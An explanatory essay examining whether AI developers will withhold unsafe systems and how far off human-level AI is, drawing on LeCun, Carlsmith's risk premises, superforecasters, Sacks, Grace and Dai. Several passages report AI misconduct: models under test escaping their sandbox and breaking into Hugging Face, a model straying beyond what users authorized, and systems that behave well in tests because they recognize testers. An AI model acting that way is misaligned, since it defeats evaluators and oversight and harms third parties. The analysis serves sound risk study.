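# Will developers hold back unsafe AI, and how far away is human-level AI?

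## Two common replies to warnings about AI, and the terms they use

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether future systems could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The usual worry is that companies will build systems more capable than people, that some will pursue aims nobody intended, and that people will be unable to stop them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, have warned of such dangers. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, thinks they are wrong. Two common replies to the warnings are that nobody will release a system they judge unsafe, and that AI as capable as a person is too far off to worry about.

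LeCun gave both replies at a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), he said that machines would without question outsmart people one day, but not for many years, and that the world could trust experts to keep AI safe. He argued that the data center running a powerful system would still have an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. By May 2026 he had left Meta and was still calling fears of extinction wrong, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

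A fair, testable version of the first reply is that every developer able to build a catastrophically dangerous system will recognize the danger in time and hold the system back. LeCun's sentence begins with "if you realize", so it covers only what developers do once they recognize the danger. A developer that released a dangerous system in good faith, after its tests missed the problem, would not prove him wrong, but the harm would be the same. The claim also has to be true of every developer, because if ten companies can build such a system and only nine refuse, the reply may still not be a good reason for calm.

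The claim that "nobody releases unsafe AI" also needs to specify how dangerous "unsafe" means. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reports that at the same event LeCun agreed with critics that today's large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT, are not safe. Companies were selling them anyway. There is no contradiction here, because the faults he had in mind were invented facts and unreliable behavior, which are far less serious than extinction. But the claim is plainly false on an everyday reading of "unsafe", and open to argument only for much graver dangers.

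The second reply combines a forecast that AI as capable as a person will not exist before some date with an inference that the date is distant enough for precautions to wait. LeCun named no date in these reports. Taylor has "many years", while Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* has "years if not decades", which is so loose that almost no outcome would contradict it. The turbojet comparison is meant to support the inference, on the grounds that engineers cannot make a machine safe before they know its design. Someone could accept that the date is decades away and still reject the inference, for instance because they expect the safety work itself to take decades.

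### Where the replies enter the case for concern

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the case for concern into six premises, which makes it easier to see what each reply would have to refute. The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith gives each premise a credence, meaning a degree of belief written as a probability, on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true.

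Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the same premises. Their answers are in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and are shown here beside his own.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
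| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
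| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith's estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. He called it highly unstable, and in a note of May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. When he left to join the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the future of the human species. That statement has no end date, so it does not directly update his figure for 2070.

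Premises 3 and 4 concern misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The term covers a wide range of faults. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody fears such a system. The argument requires misalignment bad enough that a system would accept the disempowerment of humanity in order to achieve its aims.

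The timing reply disputes premise 1, that such systems will be feasible by 2070. Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to 0.079, so the total risk is 0.079 times the probability given to premise 1. A probability of 10% gives a total of 0.8%, 95% gives 7.5%, and certainty gives 7.9%. On these numbers, believing that powerful AI is near cannot by itself produce a very high risk, while believing that it is remote can make the risk by 2070 very small. That risk is small partly because the estimate stops at 2070. For anyone who expects the systems in 2090, the danger falls after the cut-off, and Carlsmith himself says that later dates would raise his figures.

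The withholding reply bears mainly on premises 3 and 4, which require that dangerous systems look attractive to deploy and that somebody deploys them. It also bears on premise 2, which concerns incentives to deploy. The other four credences multiply to about 20%. With premises 3 and 4 at 10% each, the overall probability is 0.2%; at 90% each, it is 16%. This range is wider than the one for timing because two factors change together. But premises 3 and 4 also depend on how hard alignment is technically and whether misaligned systems would try to seize power, so a low credence in them doesn't necessarily reflect confidence that companies will hold back. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, for example, rests only partly on his expectation that less responsible developers will go ahead.

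The superforecasters show what changed inputs look like in practice. They found the timing premise more likely than Carlsmith did and still ended far below him. Up to premise 4 the two sides are fairly close: a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage from misaligned AI on the superforecasters' numbers, about 14% on his. They part over what happens next, and over whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe at all, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. (Asked for an overall probability, the superforecasters gave 1%, several times the product of their separate answers.)

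Multiplying the premises' probabilities has known weaknesses. People find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones, and every added premise tends to push the product down. A catastrophe could also arrive by a route the six premises leave out, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith's answer ranged from about 1% when he used low inputs for every premise to about 40% when he used high ones. The premises are also not independent, since early arrival would leave less time to learn how to align the systems. The arithmetic is most useful for locating disagreements. For example, Thorstad's short list of ways to resist the argument includes doubts about whether such systems are feasible by 2070 but does not include developers' restraint.

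### Four decisions that "withholding" can mean

LeCun's remarks shift between different decisions. "You just don't build it" is about whether to build the system at all. In Kahn's account, he also said that people are not stupid enough to give unlimited power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). That decision comes later, because a company can only test what it has already built. The off switch applies to a system that is already running.

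A developer can decide not to train a model, that is, not to run the long and expensive computation that produces it. Only this decision matches "don't build it". One developer can decide this alone, or several can decide it together. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the limits of acting alone. A developer with a lead can use it to do safety work, but gains only as much time as it was ahead. If a developer drops out altogether, any risk its rivals create remains.

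A developer can also train a model and refuse to use it inside the company. This is a separate matter because a model that has no customers, and that the public has never heard of, can still write software, run experiments and help design its successor.

A developer can also choose a restricted release, which gives access only to selected users or blocks some capabilities. This works only if the restriction holds. Meta offered its large language model, LLaMA, to selected researchers for non-commercial use, but Kahn reports that the whole model soon leaked online, including its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Many people outside the selected group then used it.

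Finally, a developer can keep a finished or nearly finished system from general release, temporarily or permanently. This is the ordinary sense of "withhold". A company can withhold a model in this sense while its own engineers use it heavily and a few selected users have access, but it would not be doing what LeCun described. Evidence that companies sometimes delay products supports the claim that they will withhold systems from release, but it is much weaker evidence that they would decline to train a dangerous one.

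All four decisions can involve an externality, here a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. The developer collects the revenue from a release, while most of the victims of a catastrophe would be people who had no say in the release. The developer may therefore accept a risk that others would reject, even when they agree on its size.

### What "human-level" means, and how to read a date

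Human-level AI, broadly defined, is AI that can do about everything a human mind can do. It is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed threshold. Forecasting requires a more precise definition, and small changes in its wording can move the forecast date by decades.

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much a forecast can depend on the term it uses. It surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about full automation of labor, which is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines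 that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Yet the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. This 69-year gap between nearly equivalent questions is a reason to distrust any date given without a definition.

Some forecasts use a much narrower threshold. The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI able to take over the coding work of an AI company. Such a system could exist while machines were still poor at nursing, plumbing or running a court case, so a forecast of automated coding in a few years and a forecast of HLMI in twenty can both be right. Carlsmith uses another threshold, the feasibility of power-relevant planning systems. The superforecasters gave this an 80% chance by 2070, but gave AGI only a 40% chance by then. These answers are compatible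 because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether the difference justifies so wide a gap.

Progress toward any of these thresholds is often expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

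Most published dates for human-level AI are median forecasts, which are easy to misread. For example, a forecaster might give it a 10% chance of existing by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Her median is 2045, but quoting her as saying "about twenty years away" leaves out the 10% chance that it will exist by 2030. That early chance may matter more than the median when someone argues that people needn't worry yet.

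Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2045, which she reached by weighing two cases. She thinks the chance is 60% if nobody deliberately slows AI down and 20% if governments enforce a long pause. She puts the chance of a pause at 25%, so her overall forecast is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50. The 60% is a conditional forecast, meaning it applies only if a stated assumption is true. Her median date is 2045 overall but earlier if she assumes no pause, so she could truthfully give either date.

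Published forecasts also have such conditions, which are sometimes easy to miss. AI Impacts told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that human scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption". A world war would presumably break that condition. It is unclear from the question whether a decision by developers to stop training more capable models would also break it.

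## The case that developers will hold back unsafe systems

LeCun said "you just don't build it" in passing at a press event, but he made the same claim more fully in 2023 while arguing with critics on Twitter. He wrote that until somebody has a half-credible design for superhuman AI, people who debate its safety might as well be discussing "the sex of angels". The worst outcome he could see was that researchers would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe, "and we won't deploy them."

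David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, took a similar line in September 2026. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of AI developers in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sacks was telling companies what they ought to do, while LeCun was predicting what they will do. Only the prediction gives anyone a reason for calm, since companies sometimes fail in their duties. It needs three premises:

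1. Recognition: every developer able to build a catastrophically dangerous system will recognize the danger in time, meaning before it takes the step that lets the system do the harm.
2. Cost: a developer that has recognized the danger will expect release to cost it more than it earns, and will act on that expectation.
3. No substitute: while one developer holds its system back, no one else will release an equivalent.

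If all three are true, no catastrophically dangerous system reaches the public. "Cost" here includes lost sales, damages, fines, a ruined reputation and harm to the developer's own people. An "equivalent" is any system dangerous in the same way, whoever releases it.

If the recognition and cost premises hold for every developer in the world, the no-substitute premise nearly follows, because every rival will hold back too. It matters as a separate premise when someone, such as a government or a thief with a copy of the model, could release an equivalent without facing the same costs. It also supports the cost premise, because a company that expects a rival to release an equivalent next month would lose revenue by waiting and prevent no harm.

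Anyone who relies on this argument accepts that a dangerous system is possible, so they should care a good deal about tests that reveal danger and about whether companies can stop when tests find it.

### Turbojets and repeated refinement

LeCun trusts developers because engineers have made dangerous machines safe before. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he imagined a team in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the testing, putting a thousand people on board and hoping it doesn't blow up. He said nobody would be so stupid, and he thinks people who fear a sudden AI takeover imagine developers doing just that. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes rare expertise. He considers many of those who call AI unsafe naive about this kind of work.

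He also proposed that developers hard-wire a set of objectives into the system, so that it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails while it carried out a task. He thought choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and easier than critics suppose. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that at a conference session in 2025 he was still comparing AI with airplanes and was confident that developers could make it safe by design.

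LeCun doesn't expect a single solution to the safety problem. He wrote on Twitter that nobody simply "solves" safety for turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineering for reliability is "always a process of continuous & iterative refinement." He described how this would work for AI in a conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, transcript). A company deploys a product on a small scale, and if real harm appears, it stops the deployment and corrects the fault. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and the roads had no traffic signals, but people fixed these problems one at a time.

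TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's remarks saying that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. That history weakens the premise that developers will recognize unsafe systems. Airlines mostly thought their aircraft were good enough until a crash showed they were wrong. Repeated refinement uncovers unknown dangers partly by letting unsafe versions into use, so relying on it more makes it harder for LeCun to promise that developers will hold unsafe systems back.

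Learning from accidents can still be a reasonable policy. It arguably was in aviation, because even a terrible crash killed only a few hundred people, investigators could study the wreckage, airlines could ground other aircraft of the same type, and the lessons applied to the next model. Ng reasoned similarly in his conversation with LeCun. He approved of the containment rules that biologists adopted in 1975 for recombinant DNA experiments, because even a powerful government cannot switch off an escaped pathogen. AI seemed different to him because governments can make companies shut down their servers.

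Ng's contrast holds as long as the system runs only on servers that the authorities can find and somebody notices the harm while it is still small. A leaked model does not meet the first condition. A system that could outwit the people trying to stop it would meet neither, but Ng dismissed that possibility as implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". His confidence that companies can correct their mistakes therefore depends on his forecast of when such a system will exist.

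In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, were warier of what they called a "wait and see" strategy. They argued that tracking failures after release leaves customers and the public exposed, which is especially worrying if a failure could be irreversible. They expected such failures to become more likely as AI improves, because people will rely on more capable systems in more settings, including those where mistakes do greater damage.

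Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to fix the system. LeCun's best answer is that smaller failures usually come before large ones, so small trials will give enough warning. That seems right for engines and brakes, but it would be wrong for an AI system that behaved well in every small trial and became dangerous only once it had more power. Much of the disagreement about whether developers will recognize unsafe systems is about whether they will face systems like that.

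### Customers, courts and regulators

The cost premise is plausible mostly because, in ordinary business, companies rarely sell products they know will kill their customers. In *Having our cake and eating it too*, a 2019 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Amanda Askell asked why, if competition pushes AI developers to cut corners on safety, we don't see the same thing more often in other markets. Drug companies, for example, also gain from getting to market early. In a paper with Brundage and Hadfield, she argues that customers, liability law and regulation together make companies in established industries pay for their safety failures.

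Customers refuse unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company with a bad record loses later sales. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a car without working brakes, which few people would pay much for. This works only if buyers know how safe the product is, either before they buy it or from seeing what happens to other people. The company has to know too, or it will unintentionally spend too little on safety. Passengers can't inspect aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expected it to be harder still for buyers to assess complex AI models, because even specialists struggle to explain the models' decisions.

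Liability law lets injured people sue for compensation, which gives a company that foresees lawsuits a reason to prevent injuries. It can also protect people who never bought the product. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that might have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. But a court needs evidence that links an injury to a particular product and company, which is fairly easy to get for a faulty brake and very hard to get for a harm like a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, to which many companies' systems contribute. The company must also be able to pay, but damages for a large enough disaster would exceed its assets and its insurer's, and a bad enough disaster would destroy the courts that award damages.

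Regulators can set requirements before a system is released, and so before it hurts anyone. But a regulator who can't tell how risky a system is will be too strict with some systems and too lenient with others. Askell and colleagues thought in 2019 that everyone, including developers, had an extremely limited ability to measure how much harm to expect from a given AI system. They added that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, and that rules may come too slowly because the technology changes fast.

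They judged overall that AI companies have the same incentives to be careful as other companies, but in a weaker form. This limits what the comparison with other industries can prove. Drug companies mostly keep dangerous drugs off the market while a regulator watches them and injured patients can sue, so we can learn little from their record about how companies behave without regulators or lawsuits. LeCun partly agrees. He told Ng that he was all for regulating products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs, airplanes and cars. He opposed regulating research, which Taylor reports he did not want to see "under lock and key".

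Askell and colleagues also offer some support for the cost premise. For most of their paper they assume that companies care only about profit, but they say they don't believe this. Employees and executives also care about the people their products affect, which will generally push them toward caution. Being first may also be worth less than it seems. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want and what the rules are. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, a developer may lose little by delaying a doubtful system.

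### Why a dangerous system may be bad business

A system that ignores its instructions is a worse product. An office assistant that deletes files it was told to leave alone, or a coding agent that breaks into another company's network, is a liability to the customer. Alignment, the technical work of making AI do what people intend, therefore has commercial value apart from any concern about catastrophe. Ng gave an early example in 2023. Developers had begun training their language models further to follow instructions, which made the models less toxic, and he said many companies were switching to the newer models.

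Sacks applied the point to the frontier developers in September 2026, two months after OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. In a post quoted at length in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he wrote that the market already punishes unpredictable models, and that it would be good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some raw power for reliability. People could call this alignment, he wrote, but it was also "just giving customers what they want." Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in the same debate that people need "agents they can trust to reliably do what they ask", and he thought alignment could become the deciding factor in how fast Meta scales up its models.

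This is a good reason to expect developers to fix faults that customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix faults that show up rarely or hurt only outsiders. For a customer who wants help with a cyberattack, a model that obeys is a better product. Customers also want models that persist at tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because it strayed beyond what users had authorized, the company's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness.

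Developers would also suffer in any catastrophe. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues observe that a company will take some account of a widespread disaster if it also hurts the company or its customers, though it may still give the harm too little weight. In an invented example, a company worth $500 billion would earn $20 billion by releasing a system that might cause $10 trillion of damage. The company can lose at most $500 billion, so in purely financial terms release stops being worthwhile for it once the chance of disaster passes 4% (20 ÷ 500). If we count the damage to everyone, and treat the $20 billion as the only benefit, release stops being worthwhile at 0.2% (20 ÷ 10,000). When the chance is between 0.2% and 4%, the company can expect to gain from a release that is bad for the world.

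Executives would also lose their own lives and their families', so it is very hard to believe that one would release a system they were sure would kill everybody. Self-preservation is less likely to stop an executive who puts the chance at 1%, or who wrongly puts it at zero. It restrains only people who see the danger, so this part of the cost premise can be no stronger than the recognition premise.

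An accident at one company can also hurt its whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies set up and paid for a body to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. This is a hopeful precedent for self-policing, although the companies acted only after an accident.

### Who defends developers' restraint today

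Sacks's post was a reply to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who had called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had agreed. Sacks told them to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were dangerous enough to justify it, arguing that their two companies were setting the pace. Bolt (2026) summarized the message in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a serious cyberattack.

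He does see some role for the law. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he wants developers held to account through product liability instead of a system of government approval. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his remarks to Bloomberg, adds that he would accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. He rejected Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors discuss a coordinated slowdown, saying that making a safe product is a basic obligation and companies shouldn't ask for something in exchange.

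Sacks's argument is weakest on the no-substitute premise, that nobody else will build what the leading developers hold back. He calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, and if only two companies can build the most dangerous systems, restraint by both would be enough while their lead lasted. But he also told CBS News that if American companies paused all development, China would "race ahead" and was clearly not going to stop. These views are consistent if he means a brief slowdown in the first case and a full stop in the second. Even so, his warning about China implies that restraint by the leaders would only delay unsafe systems. Ng went further in 2023, saying that asking AI labs to slow down didn't seem practical at all, given the competition among companies and countries.

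Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, bases his confidence on commercial interest. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said his company's success is "directly connected to the safe deployment of products and services" and that its value would fall if safe deployment stopped. He thinks existing American law on product liability and computer break-ins is enough. He also put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%, which would give developers little reason to hold back. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, he wants AI developed "as fast as we can". Huang gains when AI developers build more, because Nvidia sells them chips, and he doesn't decide whether they release a model.

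Many people who fund and found AI companies are enthusiastic about self-policing. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco in October 2026 as delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Their support is weak evidence that the policy will work, because they would save money even if it failed.

*Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun, who now runs his own company, AMI Labs, is untroubled even by the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, that their sandboxes were horribly designed and full of holes, and that the break-in was preventable. He added that several AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity well enough. He may well be right about the cause, in which case the remedy would be better sandboxes.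 But in 2023 he gave sandbox testing as a reason to trust developers, and the recognition premise requires every developer to do it well.

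## The case that developers will release unsafe systems anyway

Developers could release unsafe systems even if nobody wants a disaster. They might not recognize the danger, they might recognize it but decide that the risk is worth taking for them, or they might hold back while someone else releases an equivalent system. Any one of these would be enough to make LeCun's prediction wrong.

### Systems that look safe enough to release

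Carlsmith agrees that an obviously disobedient system would be hard to sell. He doesn't expect anyone to deliberately deploy a system that is plainly failing to do what they want, and he thinks even careless developers will test a system extensively first.

He worries about systems that are useful and behave well in tests but would seek power in some situation the tests left out. No company can try every input its product will meet, and the system may gain new knowledge and abilities after release. A system might also behave well because it understands what its testers are looking for. If its aims required more influence than a laboratory allows, it would have a reason to pass the tests in order to be released.

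A crude version of this happened in a simulation that contained nothing intelligent. Carlsmith quotes an account of the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to recognize, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Deleting the organisms that failed the test had selected for ones that could pass it, without any of them intending to deceive him.

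LeCun's comparison with aviation leaves out the problem that an AI system, unlike a turbojet, may behave better when it is being watched. Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to give some warning by deceiving people clumsily, as small children do. But catching clumsy lies is poor preparation for catching those of a system much cleverer than people. He allows that other AI systems might help people catch them.

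In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that safety testing is circular, because testers can trust their results only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what they are trying to find out. This seems too strong for weak models, which a developer may have independent grounds to think incapable of sustained deception, but it becomes more persuasive as models improve.

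Häggström also shows how unclear a test result can be. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. OpenAI released the model, and no such disaster followed. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had been similarly unsure whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and tested the bomb in July 1945, yet a report on the risk dated 1946 still described further work as highly desirable. Developers may learn only that a system is probably safe, with a competitor close behind, rather than get the clear warning that LeCun's "if you realize it's not safe" suggests.

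### Problems that decision-makers can and cannot see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, distinguishes two kinds of problem in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and policymakers can understand a "legible" problem, so they are unlikely to allow deployment while it looks unsolved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and leaders may well deploy a system before it is solved. Dai notes that real problems fall along a spectrum.

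A company might build a model with ten serious faults, eight of which its managers understand. As LeCun predicted, they would refuse to release it until engineers had fixed those eight, but they would then release it with the two faults they could not see.

Their caution still did some good, since the public got a model with two serious faults instead of ten. But fixing the eight also brought the release forward, leaving less time to find the other two. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have little or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it. That conclusion depends on the remaining faults being the catastrophic ones. Dai also summarizes a reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that people sometimes have to solve an obvious problem before they can make progress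 on an obscure one.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems such as the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and uncertainty about whether AI systems that help with safety research will be competent at philosophy. A release checklist seems unlikely to cover either problem.

Several of Dai's readers thought he was too generous to decision-makers. One doubted that leaders would halt even for problems they could see. This reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Grok's fault was embarrassing rather than catastrophic, so the contract is weak evidence of what leaders would do about a visible threat to everyone's life. But if the reader is right, recognizing the danger won't be enough to stop them, and a lot depends on how much the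 developer would lose by releasing the system.

### When the risk is worth taking for the one who decides

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people with normal values might use AI that they knew might end humanity, because the person who takes the risk bears only a small part of the harm. Even someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future may therefore gain more than they lose by taking it.

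In her first example, someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. They believe such systems are badly motivated and that giving them more and more resources is slowly disempowering humanity, which they care about. But their own purchase adds very little to the problem, and they would rather save the $9,900.

In her second example, someone must either deploy the largest model yet built or try to call off the project. They think models become a threat to humanity at some unknown size, and they put the chance that this model has reached it at 1%. Calling off the project would badly damage their career.

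Grace gives the argument in words, but it can also be written as an inequality. Let B be what a developer gains by releasing a system instead of withholding it, and p the chance that the system would cause a disaster. Let L be the loss from that disaster as the developer values it, in the same units as B. If the developer withholds the system, someone else may cause the same disaster anyway, and q is the chance of that. The expected loss is pL if the developer releases the system and pqL if it doesn't, so holding back saves only the difference, p(1 − q)L. A developer that compares expected gains and losses will release if

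B > p(1 − q)L.

If the career in the second example has a value of B = 1, p = 1%, and there is no chance that anyone else would cause the disaster, L has to exceed 100 to deter release. Grace says the person does not value humanity's future ten times more than their career. On these numbers, even valuing it fifty times more would not stop them. If they also think there is a 90% chance that somebody else would cause the same disaster, L has to exceed 1,000. The table gives the value L must exceed for other combinations, always with B = 1.

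| Chance of disaster from this release (p) | q = 0 | q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 20 | 200 |

The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical $500 billion company, which stopped gaining from release once the chance of disaster passed 4%. If the company thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, it stops gaining from release only once the chance of disaster passes 40%.

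Much therefore depends on q, which varies from person to person. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, points out that a company will replace an engineer who resigns, so the resignation affects safety only through the difference between the engineer and the replacement. The essay concludes that even someone who expects AI to kill everyone could justify staying. One reader objected, rightly it seems, that this doesn't work for a chief executive, who controls where the company's money goes. For most employees q is close to 1, but it should be lower for the person who decides on a release, and lower still if the company is well ahead of its rivals. Sacks's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace implies that their q is fairly low.

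Developers can also overestimate q by treating a rival's release next year as equivalent to a release today, when researchers could use the year to find the fault. The value of q also depends partly on what developers believe about one another. Five companies might each go ahead because they expect the other four to, and their expectations would be correct, although all five might prefer an agreement to stop. Researchers have studied this kind of pressure in more detail using formal models of AI races.

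The size of L is also disputed. Executives' fear for their own lives ought to make it very large, but Carlsmith observes that many people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, their country or a scientific discovery, so we can't assume that no executive would, especially if the risk looked small. Grace adds that the harm might come decades after the decision, and that many people say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity survives in the long run.

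Developers may release unsafe systems for good motives as well as for profit. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than people and keep them in a laboratory, where they do intellectual work in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans, and some of them would seize power if they had a good opportunity. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, there would be strong pressure to let them. Other people would want their help to cure cancer, win an election or defeat a military rival, and anyone who refused to use them would fall behind.

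The inequality is less discouraging when a developer is only considering a delay. If the choice is between releasing now and testing for another month, B is roughly what the company would gain from releasing a month earlier, and the testing may also reduce p. Grace's second example is harder because the person has to choose between deploying the model and trying to end the project.

Häggström thinks ignorance of the danger cannot explain why the leading companies keep building more powerful AI. Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Häggström suggests several other explanations, including market incentives, confidence that the company can handle the danger, and the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway. He also thinks each company believes it should be the one to build it first.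 By his account, distrust of DeepMind helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. This is good evidence that people will build a technology they consider very dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they will release a system they consider unsafe, because Altman and Amodei were talking about AI in general, not a particular model that they then released.

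A risk that looks acceptable once may be unacceptable when developers take it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, given the other dangers AI might help us escape. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass 50% at the 35th release (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). Real releases differ in risk, and developers may learn from earlier ones, but a company that considers only its next model will miss how the total risk grows.

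### Why one mistaken developer can be enough

The no-substitute premise can fail even if every developer is careful and unselfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who can each take some action alone, and who all want to take it only if it would do good overall. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each person estimates it with some random error. A harmful action still goes ahead if one person's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. The most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and it tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. The resulting tendency for groups to take such actions too often is the "unilateralist's curse".

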